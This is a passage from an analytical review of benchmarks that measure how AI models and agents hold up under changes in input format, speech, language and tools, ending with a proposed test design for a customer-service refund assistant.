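| Gemma4-31B | 96.7 → 94.0 | 76.1 → 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 → 94.2 | 73.9 → 65.6 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9 → 93.8 | 82.0 → 77.8 |

The mathematics losses look small, but Gemma4-31B's share of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.0%. On the science questions, its ten-point loss is as large as those of much weaker models on easier problems. The published results don't include scores for these three models working from their own transcriptions, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from misread formulas rather than later steps. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so Gemini-3.6-Flash's loss amounts to about eight of them.

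None of the three experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. The results suggest that good models now read clearly printed text almost as well in an image as when it is typed, at least when the question is easy for them. The input format still makes a substantial difference on difficult questions, where a model needs every detail and a long chain of reasoning.

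## Spoken input, and voice agents in several languages

The refund assistant has to recover the words from a phone call before it can act on them, just as it does with a photographed receipt. But speech also carries information that a transcript leaves out, such as stress. If a customer says "I didn't order the red kettle" and stresses "red", the shop has probably sent the wrong colour, but if they stress "I", someone else may have placed the order.

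### Two ways to get speech into a language model

In one design, called a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and passes it to a language model. The model gets the kind of input it handles best, developers can choose any text model, and they can read the transcript when a call goes wrong. But the transcript loses the stress on "red" and any word the recogniser gets wrong. The model can recover a wrong word only by guessing it from the context or asking the caller to repeat it.

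Transcription is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A mistake in an order number counts the same as a mistake in "the". *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 English workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had word error rates of about 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. If a refund needed three such values and the errors were independent, Whisper would get all three right about 67% of the time and Parakeet about 49%. Order numbers may be easier to transcribe than file paths, though, so the actual rates for refunds could be higher.

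The other design feeds the sound to the language model directly. A speech encoder turns short slices of sound into numbers, which the model receives in place of written words, much as it receives visual tokens from a picture. This can preserve the speaker's tone. But the model has to reason from less familiar input, and from more of it, because speech usually takes up more tokens than the same words in writing. Developers also tend to build these systems by training a text model further on speech, which can damage what it learned from text.

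### The same question, typed and spoken

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), first published in March, compared how four open models, each with roughly seven billion parameters, answered typed and spoken questions. The questions came from SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of the MMLU exam questions, and BBH, a set of 1,000 reasoning questions in four categories. A speech synthesiser read the questions aloud, and the answers depended only on the words. The table shows how many points each model lost when the questions were spoken.

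| Model | SpeechMMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 59 | about 12 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 |

Some of these losses come partly from how the models formatted their answers. In a separate sample of 300 SpeechMMLU questions, the scoring program couldn't read 114 of LLaMA-Omni's answers to spoken questions, compared with 16 of its answers to typed ones. In a similar sample from BBH, MiniCPM-o and Qwen2-Audio each scored almost seven points higher with speech than with text, because far more of their answers to typed questions were unreadable. The small BBH losses in the table could therefore become gains under different instructions.

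Qwen2.5-Omni's results are more reliable, and most of its drop in accuracy on BBH came from a single category. Each question in that category gives a chain of claims about who lies and who tells the truth, and the model must decide whether the last person is truthful. It answered 89.6% correctly from text and 52.0% from speech, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy fell by an average of under four points in the other three categories, which cover adjective order, directions and the plausibility of statements about sport.

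Transcribing the speech first raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score on BBH from 59.9 to 67.4, still below the 72.7 it scored on the original text. On SpeechMMLU, however, transcribing first lowered the score from 70.2 to 59.2. Poor recognition is unlikely to explain the drop, because a check of 200 questions from each test found a lower word error rate on SpeechMMLU (3.3%) than on BBH (4.7%). The cause may be the layout of the questions, since a spoken multiple-choice question runs the options together and a transcript doesn't necessarily separate them.

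Many of the errors were also unstable. In one set of runs, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 BBH questions correctly only when they were written and 107 only when they were spoken. Speeding up the recordings by 20% corrected 113 of the 233. But the overall score rose by only 2.2 points, or 22 questions, so at least 91 other answers must have changed from right to wrong. Speeding up a recording adds no information, which suggests that the original recordings often gave the model enough information to answer, and that two answers were nearly tied.

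The advantage shifts to speech when the answer depends on how someone spoke, which a plain transcript doesn't record. On 2,420 questions from a test that includes stress, intonation and pauses, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher from speech than from text alone, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher. Answer formatting accounts for some of this lead too.

### Similar representations, different answers

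A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-Omni, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every position in the input. Hsu and colleagues matched the sound to the written words and measured how similar the two sets of numbers were. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, uses a table K of the similarities between every pair of words in the spoken version and a table L of the same similarities in the written version. After centring both tables,

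CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A value of 1 means that the two tables are identical apart from scale.

The early-layer representations of a spoken question didn't resemble those of the written version at any layer. By the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the two had become similar, but in the late layers the models' preferences among the answers diverged. Hsu and colleagues measured these preferences by the answer margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor. On the 233 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni got right only from text, the margin over the last six layers was 0.135 higher for text. On the 107 it got right only from speech, the margin was 0.230 higher for speech.

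Those differences partly result from how the researchers sorted the questions, since a model normally favours the answer it goes on to give. Answers also tend to form late when the input is text, so the timing may have little to do with speech. The more useful finding is that a model could still answer wrongly when similarity in the middle layers was strong.

The measure is probably too coarse to catch small errors that change the answer. In a question about liars, one misheard name can reverse the answer while leaving most of the table unchanged. Hsu and colleagues ran a control that compared whole questions instead of words, pairing spoken BBH questions with the text of different questions from the same category. From the early to the middle layers, similarity rose only 0.008 less than with the correct text for Qwen2.5-Omni, and 0.003 more for MiniCPM-o.

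Qwen2-Audio's problem was different. Its representations of speech and text never became very similar, so training that brings them closer might help it more than the other two models. Hsu and colleagues also made Qwen2.5-Omni's late layers concentrate on fewer parts of the recording. The model then favoured one answer more strongly, but the experiment didn't establish that this answer was correct more often.

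### A transcript with the tone of voice attached

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, combined the two designs in a system called TextPro-SLM. A modified version of Whisper produces a transcript and, for each fragment of text, a list of numbers describing how the speaker said it. To make those numbers informative, the team trained the recogniser to reconstruct the original sound from them and the transcript. TextPro-SLM averages the lists into one and places it before the transcript, so the language model receives almost ordinary text with one extra item for tone.

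Over six sets of spoken questions, the seven-billion-parameter version of TextPro-SLM scored an average of 0.7 points below the text model. The average gap was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.3 for an ordinary cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. TextPro-SLM's results varied by question set. It scored 4.2 points below the text model on a set of exam questions and slightly above it on two other sets.

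Cui and colleagues measure the gap between the speech system and the text model it was built from, whereas Hsu and colleagues give one system both the spoken and the typed question. Any training that improves the speech system can therefore shrink Cui and colleagues' gap, even if the system recognises speech no better. When they gave the new recogniser's transcripts to the original text model, the gap was 3.6, so most of the improvement over the ordinary cascade came from training the language model. That training included spoken multiple-choice questions, with the original model's responses as the target. It probably taught the system to cope with transcripts more than it taught new facts, but testing TextPro-SLM on typed questions would show whether this is right.

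The gap was larger in mathematics:

| System | Elementary | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, typed questions | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| TextPro-SLM, spoken | 81.4 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken | 74.3 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| Kimi-Audio, spoken | 66.1 | 59.7 | 30.4 |

The text model did about equally well at all three levels, so harder questions alone don't explain the growing losses. Formulas may be harder to follow by ear, since "one over x plus two" can mean two things. The limit of 512 tokens per reply may also have cut some solutions short. The college figures all fit a set of only 46 questions. If that is the size of the set, TextPro-SLM's loss of 10.9 points there amounts to five questions. Its average loss across the three levels was 5.0 points, compared with 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

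TextPro-SLM also averaged 64.8% at identifying a speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent, ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni at 58.7%. But a single average of tone over a whole utterance can hardly record which word the speaker stressed. A variant that inserts a tone item after every five fragments of text could do so in principle, though the tests didn't include stress on individual words. The variant scored 65.8% on the same tasks and its gap in question answering was 1.1, so the extra detail did little harm to performance.

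### Handling a whole call

Callers may interrupt a voice agent, spell out a name over traffic noise or speak to someone else in the room, and the agent can't pause for a minute to think. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of the tau2-bench customer service tasks into simulated phone calls. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the tasks in text. Three commercial voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

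The text and voice scores come from different models, so the difference between them reflects more than the switch to speech. According to Ray and colleagues, voice agents on clear audio score close to text models that answer without reasoning first. Much of the gap to GPT-5 may therefore come from the lack of reasoning. The comparison between clear and realistic calls is more direct because it tests the same agents in both conditions. Accents lowered scores the most overall, but xAI's agent lost 38% of its clear-speech score while Google's was hardly affected.

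*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), from the business software company ServiceNow, also scores whole calls. A program plays the caller and talks aloud to the agent under test. Each call gets one score for accuracy, meaning whether the agent completed the task correctly, and another for conversational experience, which includes natural timing and brief replies. *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (ServiceNow, 2026) describes the current 213 scenarios, of which 50 are for an airline, 80 for an IT help desk and 83 for a healthcare personnel office. Some callers make up to four requests, and others try to access records they have no right to see. Every scenario has one correct outcome, which a program can compare with the final state of the database.

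ServiceNow announced a multilingual version of EVA-Bench on 2 December 2026 in Bogavelli's *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (2026). The company localises the scenarios as well as translating them, so Marcus Chen in the English version becomes Éric Nicolas in the French one, with a French phone number. This should avoid some of the mismatches that affected the translated text-based shop tasks.

### Accuracy in nine languages

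All six voice systems that attempted the scenarios did worse outside English, according to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a French summary that software wrote and published without a human reading it first. Accuracy on the first attempt was 17 points lower on average, with losses of 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and 6 in German. Scores for conversational experience fell by 11 points.

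English appears to be one of the nine languages. The summary reports 384 comparisons with English, which matches six systems tested on eight measures in eight other languages, and 384 doesn't divide evenly among six systems and nine languages. If so, the average loss across the five languages without published figures was about 14 points. Scores were significantly lower than in English in 153 of the 384 comparisons, or about 40%.

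English scores predicted Japanese scores poorly. Cartesia's agent fell from 86% in English to 32% in Japanese, and ElevenAgents fell from 79% to 26%, while a version of Gemini 3.8 Live scored 50% in Japanese. ElevenAgents still gave by far the most consistent conversational experience across languages, so a caller in Japan might have a pleasant conversation with it without getting the problem solved.

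Cartesia's agent succeeded in all nine languages on only 7% of the scenarios, and no system did so on more than 12%. These figures overstate the effect of language, because chance failures also add up across the nine languages. A system that succeeded 90% of the time in each language, with independent failures, would succeed in all nine on only 39% of the scenarios.

### What a text-only run would add

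A drop of 35 points in Japanese could start at any stage of the call. The system may mishear the caller, misunderstand correctly heard Japanese or handle the tools badly when names and documentation are in different scripts. The simulated caller and the model that judges the call may also work less well in Japanese. EVA-Bench combines all of this into one score. To see why that score can't identify the cause, suppose two refund assistants had these success rates:

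| Assistant | English, typed | English, spoken | Japanese, typed | Japanese, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 80 | 85 | 45 |
| Second | 90 | 80 | 50 | 45 |

Both agents lose 35 points when the call is in Japanese, so tests with only spoken calls would show no difference between them. The first copes well with typed Japanese, so its developers should look at speech recognition and other audio components. Better speech recognition would barely help the second, because it fails about as often when the customer types. The next section gives a formula for separating these combined effects.

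The typed runs would have to use the same language model as the calls. ServiceNow gave text versions of its scenarios to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but it did so to find faulty scenarios, and those results can't serve as a baseline for other companies' voice systems. Even with a matching typed run in each language, researchers would need to read the failed runs, as Caciolai and colleagues did for text agents, to tell whether a failure came from misunderstanding, poor tool use or faulty translation.

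Either explanation is plausible, because the strongest text models did far better than a small one on the localised Japanese tasks that Yano and colleagues built. Voice systems have to reply quickly, and a company that chooses a small model for its speed could see performance drop sharply in Japanese even with a perfect transcript.

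## What a test of several kinds of change should measure

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University, reports that most agents perform almost as well when their tools return errors or change format. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAgent, where changes to tools caused some of the largest losses, or with AgentPerturb, where every model lost points. Most of the disagreement comes from how the tests were designed, so comparing their designs helps show what a better test would need.

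The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which call for web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from tau-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench. They made five attempts at each task under the original conditions. The team then added tool errors, changed the format of data and tools, or reworded the instructions, and computed a ratio for each:

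robustness = min(changed score / clean score, 1)

The ratio equals one minus the relative loss, with any gain counted as no loss. For most models, the ratios for tool errors and format changes were close to 1. The ratios for rewording varied much more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

### Why the Princeton scores sit near 1

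The format changes were mild. A parameter named `reservation_id` became `reservationId`, and a departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM. The agent could read the new names in the tool definitions, and the software converted them back before running each call. No tool disappeared, and no tool kept its name while its meaning changed. That last kind of change did the most damage in OpenAgent's naming tests.

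Agents probably saw far fewer tool errors than the 20% error rate suggests. The program that adds the errors selects 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so an agent would see an error in only 0.20 × 0.105, or 2.1%, of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one. The paper's text describes the retries as the agent's own, but if the code follows the pseudocode, the program's retries cleared most of the errors before the agent saw them.

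Capping the ratio at 1 also distorts the averages. Suppose a change has no effect, and chance alone gives one model a ratio of 1.04 and another 0.96. After the cap, they average 0.98, which looks like a small loss. The cap also hides any real improvement.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they tested leave out much of what happens in use, such as database migrations, new versions of a service and rearranged documents. Their result is good evidence that agents tolerate cosmetic changes, but performance could still fall sharply under harsher ones.

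### Successes lost and failures gained

Dividing the points lost by the original failures, instead of by the clean score, gives a different picture:

rise in failures = (clean score − changed score) / (100 − clean score)

The table applies both measures to GPT-5.6-Sol's APEX-Agents result and to the two invented refund assistants from the first section.

| Agent | Clean | Changed | Relative loss | Rise in failures |
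|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34% |
| Stronger refund assistant | 90 | 72 | 20% | 180% |
| Weaker refund assistant | 40 | 26 | 35% | 23% |

GPT-5.6-Sol's loss looks negligible as a share of its successes but serious as a share of its failures, counting missing partial credit as failure. The drop may also be due to chance. For the two refund assistants, the choice of measure changes which one holds up better. The stronger one keeps a larger share of its successes, but its failures grow by a larger factor, nearly tripling.

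Both measures are valid. A shop whose staff take over every failed request needs the rise in failures to plan its staffing, because they now receive 28 requests in a hundred instead of 10. But that measure is erratic when the clean score is close to 100, just as relative loss is erratic when the clean score is close to 0. Gupta (2026) reports in *ReliabilityBench* that heavier rewording lowered an older Gemini model's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. That corresponds to 19 failures in 160 runs instead of 5, almost four times as many, and a few lucky runs could have changed that multiple a great deal. Publishing both scores and the number of runs lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

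### Average loss and worst case

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 42 kinds of change to AgentPerturb's twelve, but it tests robots instead of office agents. The models receive camera images and a written instruction, and control a simulated arm that moves objects on a table. Twenty-two of the changes are in place before the robot starts, such as a shifted camera, an unfamiliar object or a reworded instruction. The other 20 happen while it works, such as an obstacle appearing in its path or a camera cutting out.

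The team tested 17 models on eight tasks set aside for evaluation. Without changes, the models succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time. Their average success rates fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% with changes made before the task, and to between 35.3% and 81.8% with changes made during it. The table shows six of the models. The team grouped the changes made beforehand into object layout, scene, camera images, timing, robot position and language, and the weakest category is each model's lowest average across those categories.

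| Model | No change | Changes beforehand | Weakest category | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 35.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 2.8 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 4.2 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| X-VLA | 95.0 | 61.2 | 42.1 | 66.0 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 73.8 |

When the changes were made before the task began, MolmoAct2 had the highest average score of all 17 models, but it never succeeded when the timing of its actions changed. X-VLA ranked only fifth on average, but its lowest category score was higher than any other model's. Success without changes was also a poor predictor of success with them, since FastWAM did better than π0.5 at first but worse once conditions changed during the task.

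The worst case depends on how the tester groups the changes. The timing category contains only one change, while the object layout category averages eight. When each change is counted separately, all six of these models fall below 7% on at least one.

Chance also lowers the worst score. If a model's true success rate were 80% in each of twelve conditions, with 100 runs per condition, its lowest score would be between 73% and 74% on average. A tester should therefore rerun the weakest condition and report the new result instead of the original.

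Fine-tuning also helped with some kinds of change much more than others. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 demonstrations from other tasks, covering five kinds of change. On the evaluation tasks, its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a shifted camera. An average across all kinds of change would have hidden how little the training helped with the camera.

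### Repeatability, confidence, refusal and harm

Suppose two refund assistants each succeed 80% of the time. One always handles the same 80 requests out of 100 and fails the other 20. The other has an 80% chance of success on every request. If each assistant tries every request five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80 requests and the second on about 33. A shop can learn which requests the first assistant fails and send them to staff, but it can't do that with the second. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends reporting the single-attempt success rate along with the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time, which would reveal the difference.

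Rabanser and colleagues instead calculate an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over repeated attempts. An agent that approves the same refund in three attempts out of five scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five attempts gets a perfect score of 1, so this measure has the same weakness as the spread across paraphrases. All 15 models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

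A shop can tolerate more errors if the assistant's confidence shows which answers need checking. The Princeton team asked each agent for its confidence after every task and computed

confidence score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An assistant that succeeds 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 70% scores 0.79. Its confidence is right on average but gives staff no idea which refunds to check. If it instead gave 95% when it succeeded and 30% when it failed, it would score 0.97. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have hardly improved at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In a test of changing conditions, the tester should collect confidence in every condition, because an assistant that drops from 90% to 72% and remains 90% confident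 is more dangerous than one whose confidence drops too.

A test should report refusal rates separately for impossible and possible requests, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything. In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that their robot kept moving objects when its instruction didn't match the scene. They trained a check that stopped the robot in those cases, and confirmed that the check didn't reduce success on instructions the robot could carry out.

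Failures also differ in the damage they do. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for broken rules, such as an incorrect refund or a skipped identity check, and rate each as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for severity. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

They keep the safety score out of their overall score so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent with four minor violations in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent with one violation of the highest severity. Counting violations at each level of severity would distinguish the two agents.

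The test should also measure cost. In Gupta's tests, GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was no more reliable. Both models are now old, but comparing success rates alone would still miss a difference like that. The most informative figures are the total cost divided by the number of successes and the cost of the most expensive runs.

### Two changes at once

A customer who writes in Thai after the shop has renamed its tools faces the assistant with two changes. Suppose it completes 80% of requests under the original conditions, 70% with the new tools, 68% in Thai, and 50% with both. The changes cost 10 and 12 points separately, so simple addition predicts 80 − 10 − 12 = 58. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and that prediction:

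interaction = both − new tools only − Thai only + clean = 50 − 70 − 68 + 80 = −8

A negative value means that the two changes together do more damage than the sum of their separate losses. The same formula distinguishes the two voice assistants from the previous section, which both scored 80 on spoken English and 45 on spoken Japanese. For the first, the interaction is 45 − 80 − 85 + 90 = −30, so most of its loss comes from the combination of speech and Japanese. For the second, it is 45 − 80 − 50 + 90 = +5, because most of its loss already occurs with typed Japanese.

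Adding the losses stops making sense when they are large. If two changes each lower a score from 80 to 30, addition predicts a score of −20 for the combination. An alternative is to assume that each change removes a fixed share of the successes. In the Thai example, this predicts 80 × (70/80) × (68/80) = 59.5, which makes the shortfall 9.5 points. When the two methods disagree about whether the combination is worse than expected, the data don't show a clear interaction.

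*LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares the combined score with the lower of the two separate scores. In the Thai example, that would give 50 − 68 = −18, although addition already predicts 10 points of that drop. The paper's published scores do include some strong interactions. π0.5 succeeded 93.3% of the time without changes, 76.9% when the object's destination moved during the task, and 65.3% when it had to recover from a setback. Addition predicts 48.9% for the two changes together, but the actual figure was 22.9%.

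Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, applied six changes to the same 400 robot tasks and starting positions, separately and then all together. Some runs succeeded under each change alone but failed under all six together, while others failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under all six together. In one case, these two groups nearly cancelled out in the average, even though 29.0% of the outcomes had changed.

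Some of those reversals may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test for models that act with some randomness, and the share of reversals varied by only a few points. This doesn't rule out chance, because random reversals would also occur at a steady rate. Comparing two runs of the same combined condition, case by case, would show how many reversals come from the combination.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

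An altered task must still be possible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* put its 1,648 altered tasks through six rounds of human review, in which reviewers watched more than 82 hours of recordings. That number fits 40 tasks with 42 single changes each, minus a few invalid cases, so it apparently excludes tasks that combine changes. Some of the combined results look suspicious. One change alters the shape of an object and the opening it must fit, and another alters the object's colour. Five models scored 70% to 99% on each change alone, but 9% to 13% on the two together. Two other combinations that include the altered opening gave nearly the same scores. With eight tasks, succeeding at only one would give 12.5%, so the other seven may have been impossible.

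The team interprets this as a collapse in robustness, but the result would be the same if seven of the eight combined tasks had become impossible. Having a person or program complete each combined task once would rule that out. An easier substitute is the automatic check Xu and colleagues used in AgentPerturb, which required that at least one way to reach the result remained.

The verifier must work equally well in every condition. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Without those tasks, the models' accuracy rose and their confidence looked more reliable, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Translation can add more errors, as it did in the multilingual assistant tasks.

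Repeated runs in the original condition show how much results vary when nothing changes. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on every task, two runs under the same conditions will disagree on 18% of the tasks on average. If a paired test finds that 20% of results flip after a change, that is only slightly more than would flip without the change. The measure of how far agents keep the same steps across languages includes this kind of baseline, and a test of success rates should too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against reporting only the best of several runs.

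Detecting small differences takes many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates that detecting a two-point difference on its programming tasks takes about nine runs of the full test per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. A test with a fifth as many tasks would need roughly five times as many runs.

Testing only one strength of change can also mislead. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, a 2023 workshop paper, found that image models' robustness was inconsistent across degrees of shift. In the more recent *Leap-VLA*, a robot succeeded 97.5% of the time when its picture of the scene refreshed every 0.2 seconds, the normal rate. Success fell to 82.9% with a refresh every second and 61.4% with one every two seconds. After training on outdated pictures, the robot scored 95.9% and 95.5% at these slower settings, so the training added 13 points at one second and 34 at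 two.

Refresh time is a single physical quantity, so its levels are easy to compare. Gupta's levels of rewording are harder to interpret because the higher level adds distracting details and corrections by the user as well as more rewording.

Finally, a test should include some changes that require the agent to act differently. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found that robot models made nearly the same movements when meaningless text replaced their instructions. A model that ignores its instructions will pass every paraphrase test, so the tester also needs instructions that require different actions.

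### What a single score hides

The Princeton team averages its measures into one reliability score, with equal weight for consistency, robustness and confidence. Robustness is the average of the three ratios, so each ratio counts for one-ninth of the total. A model that lost 30% of its successes whenever customers reworded a request, with no other fault, would lose only 0.033 from its overall score. A shop comparing models in a ranking would hardly notice that difference, even though its customers would notice the failures.

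A single number is useful because it makes trends visible. Rabanser and colleagues used one to show that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years. They also encourage users to choose their own weights, since consistency matters for refunds but can be a drawback in a brainstorming tool.

Weighting the score by a shop's real traffic makes it more meaningful but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 70% of requests are typed in English, 20% are English photographs, 8% are typed in Thai and 2% are Thai photographs, with success rates of 90%, 84%, 80% and 40%. The weighted average is 87%, which is the right figure for predicting how many refunds will succeed. But doubling the success rate for Thai photographs would raise it by less than one point, even though most of those customers don't get their refund. Deciding whom the assistant can serve therefore requires the separate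 results.

### A test for the refund assistant

The shop's main test could use 200 real requests and three changes: new tool names, Thai instead of English, and a photographed receipt instead of typed details. Testing every combination of these changes, including no changes, gives eight conditions. With five attempts at each request in each condition, the test takes 8,000 runs.

That gives 1,000 attempts per condition. If they were independent, the interaction of −8 in the earlier example would have a margin of error of about six points, so the shop could probably detect it. With 400 attempts, the margin would be about nine points. Repeated attempts at one request aren't fully independent, so the analysis should resample whole requests, as Sawada and Kasahara did with tasks. If the budget is too small, the shop should cut attempts per request before it cuts requests, but keep at least two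 attempts per request to measure ordinary variation.

Two smaller sets of runs would complete the test. The first uses stronger versions of each change, such as a tool whose meaning has changed, casual Thai mixed with English, and a blurred photograph. Testing two extra levels of each of the three changes, with two attempts per request, adds 2,400 runs. The second uses 50 requests that the assistant can't complete, for example because the order number is missing and the customer doesn't have it. Five attempts per request in each of the eight conditions add 2,000 runs.

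Before any of this, a Thai speaker should complete every altered request with the same tools, using real Thai receipts, with Thai calendar dates and Thai spellings of names. The verifier should check the payment records for one refund of the right amount to the right person, since this works the same way in any language. People should read a sample of the assistant's messages in both languages.

| Result | What the shop should publish |
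|---|---|
| Success | Successes and failures per 100 requests in each of the eight conditions |
| Repeatability | Share of requests solved in all five attempts, and in at least one |
| Combined changes | The interaction for each pair of changes, with its margin of error |
| Weakest condition | Its score from a fresh set of runs |
| Confidence | Share of failures among the refunds the assistant was most sure of |
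| Refusal | Refusals of impossible requests, and of possible ones |
| Harm | Number of wrong payments and privacy breaches, with the largest sum lost |
| Cost | Total cost per completed refund, and the cost of the most expensive runs |

The results apply to one version of the model and its harness. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating such tests at regular intervals, because the surrounding software keeps changing. Whenever its model provider or payment company announces an update, the shop could rerun the original condition and the one with the lowest score. It would repeat the full test only if either score changed by more than it normally varies.

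## Whether these weaknesses limit use outside the laboratory

In 2024, Shu and Yu concluded that language models were "too fragile to navigate in complex environments". A test score can't establish that on its own, because "too fragile" compares a weakness with the needs of a particular job. The full argument has four premises:

1. The conditions of use differ from those of training.
2. Performance falls when they differ.
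3. The fall is too large for the task.
4. Nobody can notice the failures or contain them in time.

All four conditions must hold before fragility alone rules out using a model for a task. Shu and Yu tested only the first two. Their systems answered questions, so a failure changed nothing in the outside world. Shu and Yu also didn't say what score would have been good enough.

### A different language can mean different sources

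A company has some control over the first premise. It can train a model on more varied examples, or narrow the job until daily use looks much like the test. Both are harder to do when the model is an agent working on the live web, because other people control the material it depends on.

In *Three AI Agents, Two Countries, and One Very Uneven World Wide Web*, Pakzad (2026) asked three agents to update country profiles in a World Bank database about government purchasing. OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Meta's Muse each received the task in English for the United States and in Farsi for Iran. They had to list missing or outdated fields, find current information (preferably from official and legal sources) and prepare a request to change the profile.

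Claude asked for permission before opening websites, which left a record of where it looked. It made nine requests in each task. In the American task, all were for .gov sites, while in the Iranian task they were mainly for Iranian (.ir) sites, but also for Persian Wikipedia. A benchmark built on translations of a fixed set of documents, as the multilingual assistant tasks were, can't reproduce this difference, because the agent gets the same facts in every language.

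The language and the country changed together, so this test can't show which mattered. An agent would probably need Iranian government sites to research Iran even if the request were in English.

Claude also had a problem unrelated to language. It couldn't load the live country profiles, partly because its network restrictions blocked the data file. It asked Pakzad to upload the page, and when she skipped the question, it took figures from another World Bank service. Those figures were from 2018, while the live profile was from 2022, so Claude started from older information than the other two agents.

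A larger audit, Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, shows how easily such differences can be mistaken for properties of the model. It examines how AI systems answer questions about Iran, using 36 prompts in Persian and 12 in English. The researchers had to redo the work after learning that their testing platform sent some models' searches through its own index. In the new version, they made sure one set of runs used each model's own search and kept it separate from the rest. They concluded that the search system explained much of what they had previously called the model's personality.

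The first premise is therefore usually true for agents on the web, where several conditions tend to change at once. It is less likely to be true for an agent that works only with a company's own database and documents, because the company can decide when those change.

### Does skill bring robustness with it?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the best-developed case against the second premise in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that models become robust on a task as they master it, so robustness needs less separate attention from researchers.

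One study tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on the reviews to 45% on the science questions. Each model answered every question in 24 versions, which combined two paraphrases, two different numbers of solved examples, three noise settings (one with no noise) and two temperatures. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers were the same.

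Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate, and for 81% to 94% of the reviews they gave the same answer to all 24 versions. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer all 24 versions correctly only about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore conclude that the models are much more consistent than their accuracy alone would imply.

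Models easily beat that baseline because their errors usually cluster on the hardest questions. If a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 40, its consistency is at least 60%, compared with practically zero for the random baseline. The difference shows only that some questions are harder than others. Part of the correlation also follows from how the measures are defined. At 99% accuracy, for example, at least 76% of the questions must have 24 identical answers, wherever the errors fall.

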